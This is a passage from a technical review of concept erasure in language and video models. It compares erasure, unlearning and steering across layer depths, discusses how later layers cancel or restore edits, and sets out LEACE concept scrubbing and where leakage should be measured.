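7. Resample the test texts and compute the difference between layers within each resample, because all layers share the same texts.

The second step matters because a layer may have little control information to lose. Suppose an edit lowers profession accuracy from 60% to 59% at an early layer and from 80% to 77% at a middle layer. The edit does less damage at the early layer, but someone who wants to share useful activations would still prefer the middle layer because its accuracy remains higher.

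Sampling error can also look like an effect of depth. In the earlier example, with 100 fitting examples per class and means 2 standard deviations apart, the edit removed about a fifth of the squared difference between the means. If the means were 8 standard deviations apart at another layer, the same procedure would remove about four fifths. Repeating the comparison with more fitting examples would show how much of the gap between the layers is due to sampling error.

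Curves measured before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards, especially at late layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning at seven relative depths. Activations changed more in layers closer to the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs. On average, the last layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2. Obliviator's results on fine-tuned BERT come from the final representations, so they may not apply to earlier layers.

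### LEACE at different layers of BERT

Billa also applied LEACE at each of BERT-base's 12 layers to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Billa measured how much the edit reduced the distance between the activations of minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ mainly in the concept, and reports results for four of the layers.

| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
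|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Random edits of the same size changed the distances by at most 0.7%. All three concepts had a larger effect at layers 9 and 11 than at layers 3 and 6, possibly because BERT computes them gradually.

LEACE removes the linear signal at any layer, apart from sampling error, and the distances between paired inputs don't measure what a nonlinear probe could recover. The distances therefore don't show that leakage was lower at the later layers. At least 90% of the distance remained in every case.

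The limited evidence on damage suggests that erasing a concept at an early layer can do more damage while having little effect. When Billa erased entailment, the cosine similarity between original and edited activations was 0.941 at layer 3, 0.953 at layer 5 and 0.964 at layer 7. The layer 3 edit therefore changed the activations most of the three, yet it barely reduced the distance between paired inputs.

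The effect on a task can change direction with depth. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a sentence-inference test from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved performance on average. Billa treats the erasure experiment only as supporting evidence for the work on fine-tuning.

### Eleven depths in a video model

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, tested more depths in Wan2.2-5B, a model that generates video from text. They edited activations in its text encoder, a 24-layer transformer that processes the prompt. Their method, CLEAR, trains a sparse autoencoder and compares its features on prompts with and without the target concept. It then changes an activation h to

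h − γv

where v is the part of the activation that the autoencoder attributes to the concept, and γ is the strength of the edit.

The table shows the results for removing nudity. Consistency is the similarity between the video and the prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Edited layer | Frames with nudity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
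| 8 | 11.2% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 12 | 4.6% | 11.0 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 10.0 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.3 |
| 20 | 13.4% | 16.5 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.5 |

Edits up to layer 16 removed most of the nudity but greatly reduced consistency. Edits at later layers removed less nudity and preserved more consistency. Layers 6, 12, 14, 18, 20 and 22 are all on the Pareto frontier among these edits, so the best depth depends on how much loss of consistency is acceptable. Part of that loss is intended, because the prompts still ask for nudity.

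Much of this pattern could come from the strength of the edits rather than their depth. Xie and colleagues also varied γ, apparently at layer 18, the layer CLEAR selected for nudity.

| Strength γ | Frames with nudity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.4% | 19.4 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 17.5 |
| 12 | 3.2% | 9.3 |

At γ = 12, the results are close to those for layer 16 in the first table. Raising the strength at one layer therefore reproduced most of the difference between the earlier and later layers. With a single edit per layer, we can't tell whether one layer has a better curve or just received a stronger edit.

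At layer 18, nudity appears in 32.9% of frames in the study's comparison of layers but in 10.9% in another of its experiments. The layer comparison may have used a weaker edit, since its result is close to the one for γ = 8.

The best layer also varied between concepts. In a coarse search, Xie and colleagues found the lowest rates at layer 8 for parachutes, layer 12 for springer dogs and layer 16 for nudity. CLEAR tends to select layers where features specific to the concept are active and features shared with other prompts are not. It selected layers 6, 2 and 18 for the same concepts. CLEAR took one training run instead of five, but left somewhat more of each concept in the videos.

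All these measurements come from the finished videos, so they also reflect everything the model did after the edit. They don't measure how much of the concept a new probe could find at the edited layer.

### Changing the weights of one layer

Unlearning experiments address a related question by editing weights instead of activations. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget high-school chemistry but keep its knowledge of history and law. They trained in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and also tested the model in German, French, Hindi and Italian. The table shows the average accuracy for each group of languages when they changed only layer 2 or only layer 30 of the model's 32 layers.

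| Questions | Languages | Before | Layer 2 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Used in training | 78.0% | 1.3% | 77.3% |
| Chemistry | Not used | 72.5% | 0.8% | 71.5% |
| History and law | Used in training | 69.3% | 47.3% | 69.3% |
| History and law | Not used | 51.5% | 2.8% | 51.5% |

Training layer 2 severely damaged the model's performance in languages that were not part of the training, while training layer 30 had almost no effect. The low chemistry scores at layer 2 make the forgetting look more selective than it was. The questions have four answer options, so a model that knew no chemistry could get about 25% by guessing. A score near zero suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

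Li and colleagues conclude that unlearning should target layers 8 to 23, where sentences with the same meaning have similar activations across languages. They report that training a layer in this region removed the targeted knowledge in all tested languages and preserved general abilities. The best layer depended on the unlearning algorithm. Their reason for choosing middle layers is specific to multilingual models and may not apply to erasing gender from English biographies.

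### What steering adds

Steering experiments cover more models and layers, but they are weaker evidence about erasure because a layer can be good for inducing a behaviour without being good for removing information about it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models toward 12 concepts, such as joy and evil, at early, middle and late layers. Steering at early layers produced fewer words related to the concept. Some of their measurements used very high steering strengths. Their theory suggests that at such strengths the steering vector overwhelms everything else in the residual stream, so the output layer reads the vector almost directly. Early-layer steering may have produced fewer related words at these strengths because a vector from an early layer represents "evil" in a form that the next layers can use but the output layer cannot.

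Khan and colleagues found that steering at ordinary strengths became harder at later layers. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

| Model | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Mean coefficient for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 12 of 100 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 27 of 100 | 3.84 |
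| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | 2 of 75 | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 46 of 100 | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0 of 300 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 0 of 300 | 6.71 |

If they did not scale the coefficients to each layer, larger activations could explain at least some of this trend. They tested no layers in the first 46% of any model and left side effects for future work.

### Choosing a layer by class separation

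Testing every layer is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to choose one. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used the discriminability index d′. They projected the activations of two classes, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, onto the line between the class means and calculated

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean positions of the classes on that line and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. A higher d′ means that the classes are further apart relative to their spread.

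The tests covered five behaviours in three models. A full search tried five strengths at each of 22 layers, which took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs, and trying the top three layers took 15. The table shows the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

| Activations used for the steering vector | Highest d′ | Best of the top three |
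|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a written response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

d′ can narrow the search, but using it to choose a single layer is unreliable if the vector comes from the last token of the response. Hundia and colleagues compared these shortcuts only with the full search. Comparing them with three random layers, or with always using the middle layer, would show how much of their success is due to d′.

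They also computed d′ on the same activations they used to find the class means, which can inflate it. With 300 independent examples per class and equal variation in 100 directions, two classes with no real difference would have a d′ of about 0.8. Computing d′ on separate examples would avoid this inflation.

A high d′ shows that a layer has a strong linear signal for the target concept, so there is more to remove. It does not measure nonlinear signal or how far the target concept overlaps with control concepts, which also matter for erasure. Two layers could have the same d′ for gender even though removing gender damages profession information at only one of them. A better rule for selecting layers would also use validation data to measure how well a nonlinear probe recovers the target concept after LEACE and how much accuracy drops on the control concepts.

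### Whether middle layers are best

These studies give some support to avoiding the extremes, but they don't agree on a best depth.

| Study | Kind of edit | Relative depths compared | Most favourable depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | LEACE on activations | 25% to 92% in the reported results | 75% or 92%, by reduction in distance |
| Xie and colleagues | Suppressing sparse features | 8% to 92% | 33%, 50% or 67% in the coarse search |
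| Li and colleagues | Changing weights | 6%, 94% and a middle region | Within 25% to 72% |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Steering | Early, middle and late | Middle to late |
| Khan and colleagues | Steering | 47% to 92% | Earliest tested in each model |
| Hundia and colleagues | Steering | 24% to 97% | Varies by behaviour and model |

Middle layers may be the best place to remove an abstract concept, because the network may have computed the concept by then but not yet used it to predict the next word. This argument is weaker for simple concepts that are already available in the first layers, such as whether a word is a noun.

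One result from Xie and colleagues counts against always choosing a middle layer. When they removed the part of CLEAR's objective that rewards separation between concepts, CLEAR selected layers 13 to 15 of 24 for all three concepts. Parachutes then appeared in 27.0% of frames instead of 18.4%, and springer dogs in 14.0% instead of 4.8%. For nudity, the middle layer did slightly better, with 9.4% compared with 10.9%.

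Obliviator's results on final representations also show that late erasure can work. The failure at layer 30 in the unlearning experiment therefore shouldn't count against erasing activations at late layers. Someone who wants to share a model's final activations has to edit them directly anyway, because removing a concept earlier doesn't guarantee that it stays removed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

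None of these studies compares complete curves of leakage against damage at several depths, with the eraser and probes refitted at each. Such an experiment could test Avitan and colleagues' 39 text settings, which they ran at half depth, at the seven relative depths Billa used: 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. It should also include half depth so that the new results can be compared with the old ones.

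At each depth, researchers would run LEACE, INLP, Obliviator and MANCE++, saving every step and following the protocol above. The main result would be one table for each combination of eraser, concept and model, showing the lowest leakage within each damage budget. The table below uses invented numbers and leaves out some depths to save space. Leakage and budgets are in percentage points.

| Relative depth | Original leakage | Original control accuracy | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
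|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24 | 62% | 15 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 70% | 16 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 42 | 77% | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 79% | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 80% | 21 | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Here, a depth of 0.5 is best with a budget of 1 or 3 points, and a depth of 0.75 is best with 5 or 10. Leaving the activations unedited should count as an option at every budget.

If middle layers are generally better, leakage should be lower there than in both early and late layers for most concepts, models and budgets. Researchers should decide which layers count as the middle before they see the results. They should also repeat the gender experiment with equal numbers of women and men in every profession, to see whether the differences between layers remain.

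Because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, confirming small differences between layers would require several random seeds and many settings. The computing time looks manageable. At the speed Avitan and colleagues measured for MANCE++ on Qwen2.5-1.5B, running it once in 39 settings at seven new depths would take about 36 hours on a single graphics processor, though larger models would take longer.

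## What later layers do with an edit

A curve measured at the edited layer shows how the edit changed the activations there. Later layers can change both leakage and damage before the network produces an output. They can rebuild the concept from other tokens or from traces that the eraser left, and they can shrink or enlarge the disturbance from the edit. If they don't use the edited direction, removing it has no effect on the output.

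### Following one edit through the next layer

Suppose half the biographies are about women, and each activation has three entries. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men. The second depends on the latest pronoun: 1 for "she", −1 for "her" and 0 for "he" or "him", with "she" and "her" equally common. The third is always 0. The next layer computes

f(x) = (0, 0, 2|x₂| − 1)

and adds the result to the residual stream.

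| Biography | Activation | After LEACE | One layer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, "she" | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Woman, "her" | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Man | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |

LEACE sets the first entry to zero and leaves the second unchanged, because the second averages 0 for both women and men. No linear probe can then predict gender from the edited activations better than a constant guess, but one layer later a linear probe can predict it perfectly from the third entry.

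The second entry still contained information about gender after the edit, and a nonlinear probe at the edited layer would have found it. The next layer added no information about gender. In general, if an eraser edits every token's activation and nothing bypasses the edit, no later layer can contain more information about the concept than the edited activations do. The best possible nonlinear probe at the edited layer therefore shows how accurately any probe could predict the concept from later layers at most, but a linear probe doesn't. *LEACE* notes that a second classifier can recover the concept even from the class probabilities of a logistic regression on erased activations.

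The ceiling disappears if the eraser edits only some of the tokens. Suppose it removes gender completely from the last token, and attention in the next layer then adds 0.3 times the activation of an earlier token, where the gender entry is still 1 for women and −1 for men. The last token's gender entry becomes 0.3 or −0.3, and a new probe can recover gender by using larger weights. Attention can also restore information about profession that the edit destroyed at the last token, so damage may decrease from the edited layer to the output while leakage increases.

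### How a disturbance grows or fades

Let Δ be the change that an edit makes to an activation. If Δ is small, the next layer's contribution changes by about JΔ, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. The layer adds its contribution to the activation, so the disturbance becomes Δ + JΔ. If JΔ = λΔ, this equals (1 + λ)Δ, so the disturbance is unchanged at λ = 0, vanishes at λ = −1 and grows when λ is positive. Small effects can compound across layers. If the same direction had λ = 0.1 in ten successive layers, the disturbance would grow to 2.6 times its original size, and with λ = −0.1 it would shrink to 35%.

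Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found strong cancellation between layers in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma. In roughly the first two thirds of these networks, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that if both are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

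The cancellation was selective. In 50 cases where one layer opposed the previous one, λ was estimated for each of the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was largest. Together, these directions accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancelled some directions completely and reinforced others. In 50 cases without cancellation, most values were close to 0. These estimates cover only the part of the response along the disturbance, and the layer may also write in other directions.

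For erasure, this suggests that the effect of an edit may depend heavily on the direction it removes. If one layer writes gender in a direction that the next layer cancels, erasing that direction between the two layers could greatly reduce measured leakage but have almost no effect on the output. Patrawala and colleagues did not erase any concepts, so this is a prediction. They found no such cancellation between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and they did not test BERT, which many erasure studies use.

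### Compensation for a missing component

Other evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers replace the output of one part of a network, often with that part's output on an unrelated text. Most of this work used models that are several years old. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays.

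One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score, or logit, of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large.

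In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more to the same word's score. Some later feed-forward layers, which had been lowering that score, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe these individual examples as largely anecdotal. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

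Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of facts. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B, later components partly compensated for many heads on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the prediction improved.

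Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before computing word scores, the model divides the final activation by a scale S, which is proportional to the activation's length. If ablation shortens the activation, the new scale S′ is smaller and all the remaining scores grow. When nothing else responds to the ablation, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

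Erasure can cause the same rescaling, because projecting out a direction shortens the activation. The output may then look less damaged even though none of the lost information has returned, so self-repair isn't a measure of leakage.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested compensation in newer models. When they removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output often switched from opposing that contribution to pointing in the same direction. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution produces activations that never occur in normal use, and that this response may be unrelated to the ordinary cancellation.

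It is unclear how far these results apply to erasure. Ablating a head removes only what that head wrote, and the same concept may remain elsewhere in the residual stream. Applying an eraser to the whole stream leaves later layers less information to work from, so they may compensate less.

### Concept scrubbing

One way to stop later layers from restoring a concept is to erase it again at each one. *LEACE* introduces a procedure for this called concept scrubbing.

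1. Compute the input to the first layer for all the fitting texts.
2. Fit LEACE on these activations and apply it.
3. Run the layer on the edited activations to get the input to the next layer.
4. Fit a new eraser on that input, and continue to the last layer.

Each eraser is thus fitted on activations that all the earlier erasers have changed. Without any edit, the activations one layer later in the pronoun example would be (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and gender would lie along (1, 0, 1). An eraser fitted on these clean activations removes only that direction, but after the first edit, gender lies along (0, 0, 1).

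| Biography | After the first edit and the next layer | Eraser fitted on clean activations | Eraser fitted in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, "she" | (0, 1, 1) | (−0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Woman, "her" | (0, −1, 1) | (−0.5, −1, 0.5) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Man | (0, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

With the clean eraser, a linear probe can still read gender from either the first or the third entry. Fitting in sequence removes this linear signal, but a nonlinear probe can still read gender from the second entry, so another layer could restore the linear signal.

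*LEACE*'s main experiment scrubbed part-of-speech tags from seven language models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and as many to test them. As a control, the researchers erased the same number of random directions at every layer. They also tested SAL, a similar linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between the activation's entries. The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting words by frequency alone.

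| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

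Random erasure barely changed the loss, while LEACE added 1.04 to 2.93 bits per byte. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. SAL increased the loss even more in every model, which they attribute to the method damaging other information.

Some of the increase under LEACE may be damage too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the word-frequency baseline, which uses no grammar or context. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't by itself make a model worse than that. It seems more likely that repeated edits produced activations that the fixed layers could not process properly. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edits.

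The placement of the edits also limits what the experiment shows. The researchers edited each layer's input just after normalisation, a point the residual stream normally bypasses, so the stream probably still carried part-of-speech information, although no layer received it in linear form. This kind of scrubbing can test whether a model relies on a concept, but it wouldn't protect anyone whose data are in the stream.

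### Where a concept is readable and where the network uses it

A network may not depend on a concept at the layers where a probe can read it. In BERT, linear probes read part-of-speech tags best at fairly early layers. But when *LEACE* erased the tags from one layer at a time, word prediction worsened only mildly for layers up to 8, and most at layer 11 of 12. The paper interprets this to mean that the tags affect BERT's predictions mainly at layer 11.

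A small effect from an early edit could also mean that later layers recovered the concept. After an edit at layer 3, BERT has nine more layers that could reconstruct the tags from nonlinear traces, compared with one after an edit at layer 11. The small effect therefore doesn't prove that the early layers don't use the concept. Training new probes at each layer after the edit would show whether the tags had come back.

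The opposite error is also possible, because a large effect may have little to do with the concept, as INLP's results for dependency labels showed earlier. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also erased two sets of part-of-speech tags. The table compares all three sets with random controls. It gives BERT's word prediction accuracy, in per cent, when the input included the word to predict. Without an edit, accuracy was 94.1%.

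| Erased labels | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control | INLP | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 dependency labels | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| 45 fine part-of-speech tags | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| 12 coarse part-of-speech tags | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 90.2 |

Mean projection and LEACE lowered accuracy more than their controls did for all three label sets, while INLP did so only for the coarse tags. This supports the claim that BERT uses all three kinds of information, but it doesn't measure how much. A probe predicted the dependency labels equally well after mean projection and after LEACE, but word prediction accuracy fell by 14.6 points after mean projection and by 7.3 after LEACE. About half of the drop after mean projection may therefore come from damage to other information.

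The losses were also concentrated in certain kinds of words. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased the coarse tags, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points with either method, while accuracy on verbs didn't change. BERT may need the tags mostly to predict function words, although some categories seem to have had only a few dozen test words.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a gap between the information that can be read from a model's activations and the information the model uses, in models that handle both text and images. They used mean projection to remove the difference between text and images while the model solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, editing layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points.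 None of 101 random directions matched the effect.

Two other models in the study, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Removing a direction derived from the generation pathway hurt performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions derived from it hurt performance broadly, not specifically on spatial problems.

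Zhang and colleagues conclude that the understanding pathway encodes spatial information but is not the place to intervene on it. That is a weaker claim than saying the models don't use this information. The directions they removed from the pathway overlapped with the main directions of variation in the activations, so the edit disrupted many abilities, and any specifically spatial effect would have been hard to see. A more selective eraser might produce a different result.

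### Editing one layer or several

Single-layer edits show which layers matter, but they can miss a concept that the network stores more than once. Suppose two layers each write a copy of gender, and a later layer can use either. Erasing either copy alone changes nothing, so only an edit that removes both will show that the network depends on gender. Editing many layers avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which of them mattered, and each additional edit can do more damage.

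Editing more layers doesn't always have a larger effect. In Chameleon-7B, the changes in logic and navigation accuracy differed by 33.2 points when Zhang and colleagues edited layer 5 alone and by 32.0 points when they edited layers 0 to 7. If later computation depends on this direction at layer 5, editing the neighbouring layers as well would add little.

Another of their models, Emu3, was sensitive to edits in both its first eight layers and its last eight. Edits to the two groups lowered accuracy across tasks in nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Emu3 stores redundant copies of the spatial information. But if the copies could fully replace each other, editing one group alone should have had little effect, so the two groups may instead be stages of a single computation.

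The best number of layers to edit also depends on how the network responds to disturbances. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that compresses the input to each feed-forward layer into 48 active features and discards the rest. They steered both this model and an ordinary transformer toward concepts such as religion or war, using features from a sparse autoencoder for the ordinary one. In early trials, steering at several layers balanced concept strength and fluency better in the new model, while steering at a single layer worked better in the ordinary one.

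In Mack and colleagues' explanation, each bottleneck filters out noise from earlier edits, so many small edits can add up without moving the activations far from normal. If so, editing several layers would work better in networks that filter out disturbances, and editing a single layer would work better in networks that let them accumulate. But Mack and colleagues give no figures for the early trials, and their main comparison changed both the network and the number of edited layers at once. The effects were also small, with peak concept scores of about 0.23 for the new model and 0.18 for the ordinary one on a scale from 0 to 2. For erasure, the same filtering might limit damage, or it might remove weak traces of the concept that a later layer could use to restore it.

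### Where to measure

The right place to measure depends on the reason for erasing the concept.

| Question | Where to measure | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do stored or shared vectors reveal the concept? | The vectors that others can access | Leakage, with several kinds of newly trained nonlinear probe |
| Does the network rely on the concept? | The output, and each layer after the edit | Loss of performance compared with random edits, and whether the concept returns |
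| Does the edit change what the system does? | The output in the intended use | The behaviour itself, such as error rates for women and men |

Someone who receives activations can apply any computation to them, including the network's own later layers, so privacy doesn't depend on what the original network would have done next. If an organisation shares activations from several layers or tokens, the probe should receive all of them together, because one vector may still contain what the eraser removed from another.

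Testing whether a network relies on a concept requires measuring both how much the output changes after the concept is removed and whether probes can find the concept again in later layers. Suppose the output hardly changes. If probes find the concept again two layers later, the test is inconclusive, because the network may have used the restored copy. If the concept stays absent, the result is much better evidence that the network doesn't need it for the texts tested.

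Behaviour can change without full removal of the concept, and full linear removal may change behaviour less than expected. The effect also depends on whether anyone retrains the part of the system that reads the edited activations. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's final activations of the biographies and measured the gap in how well a profession classifier recognised women and men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, four fifths of its original size.
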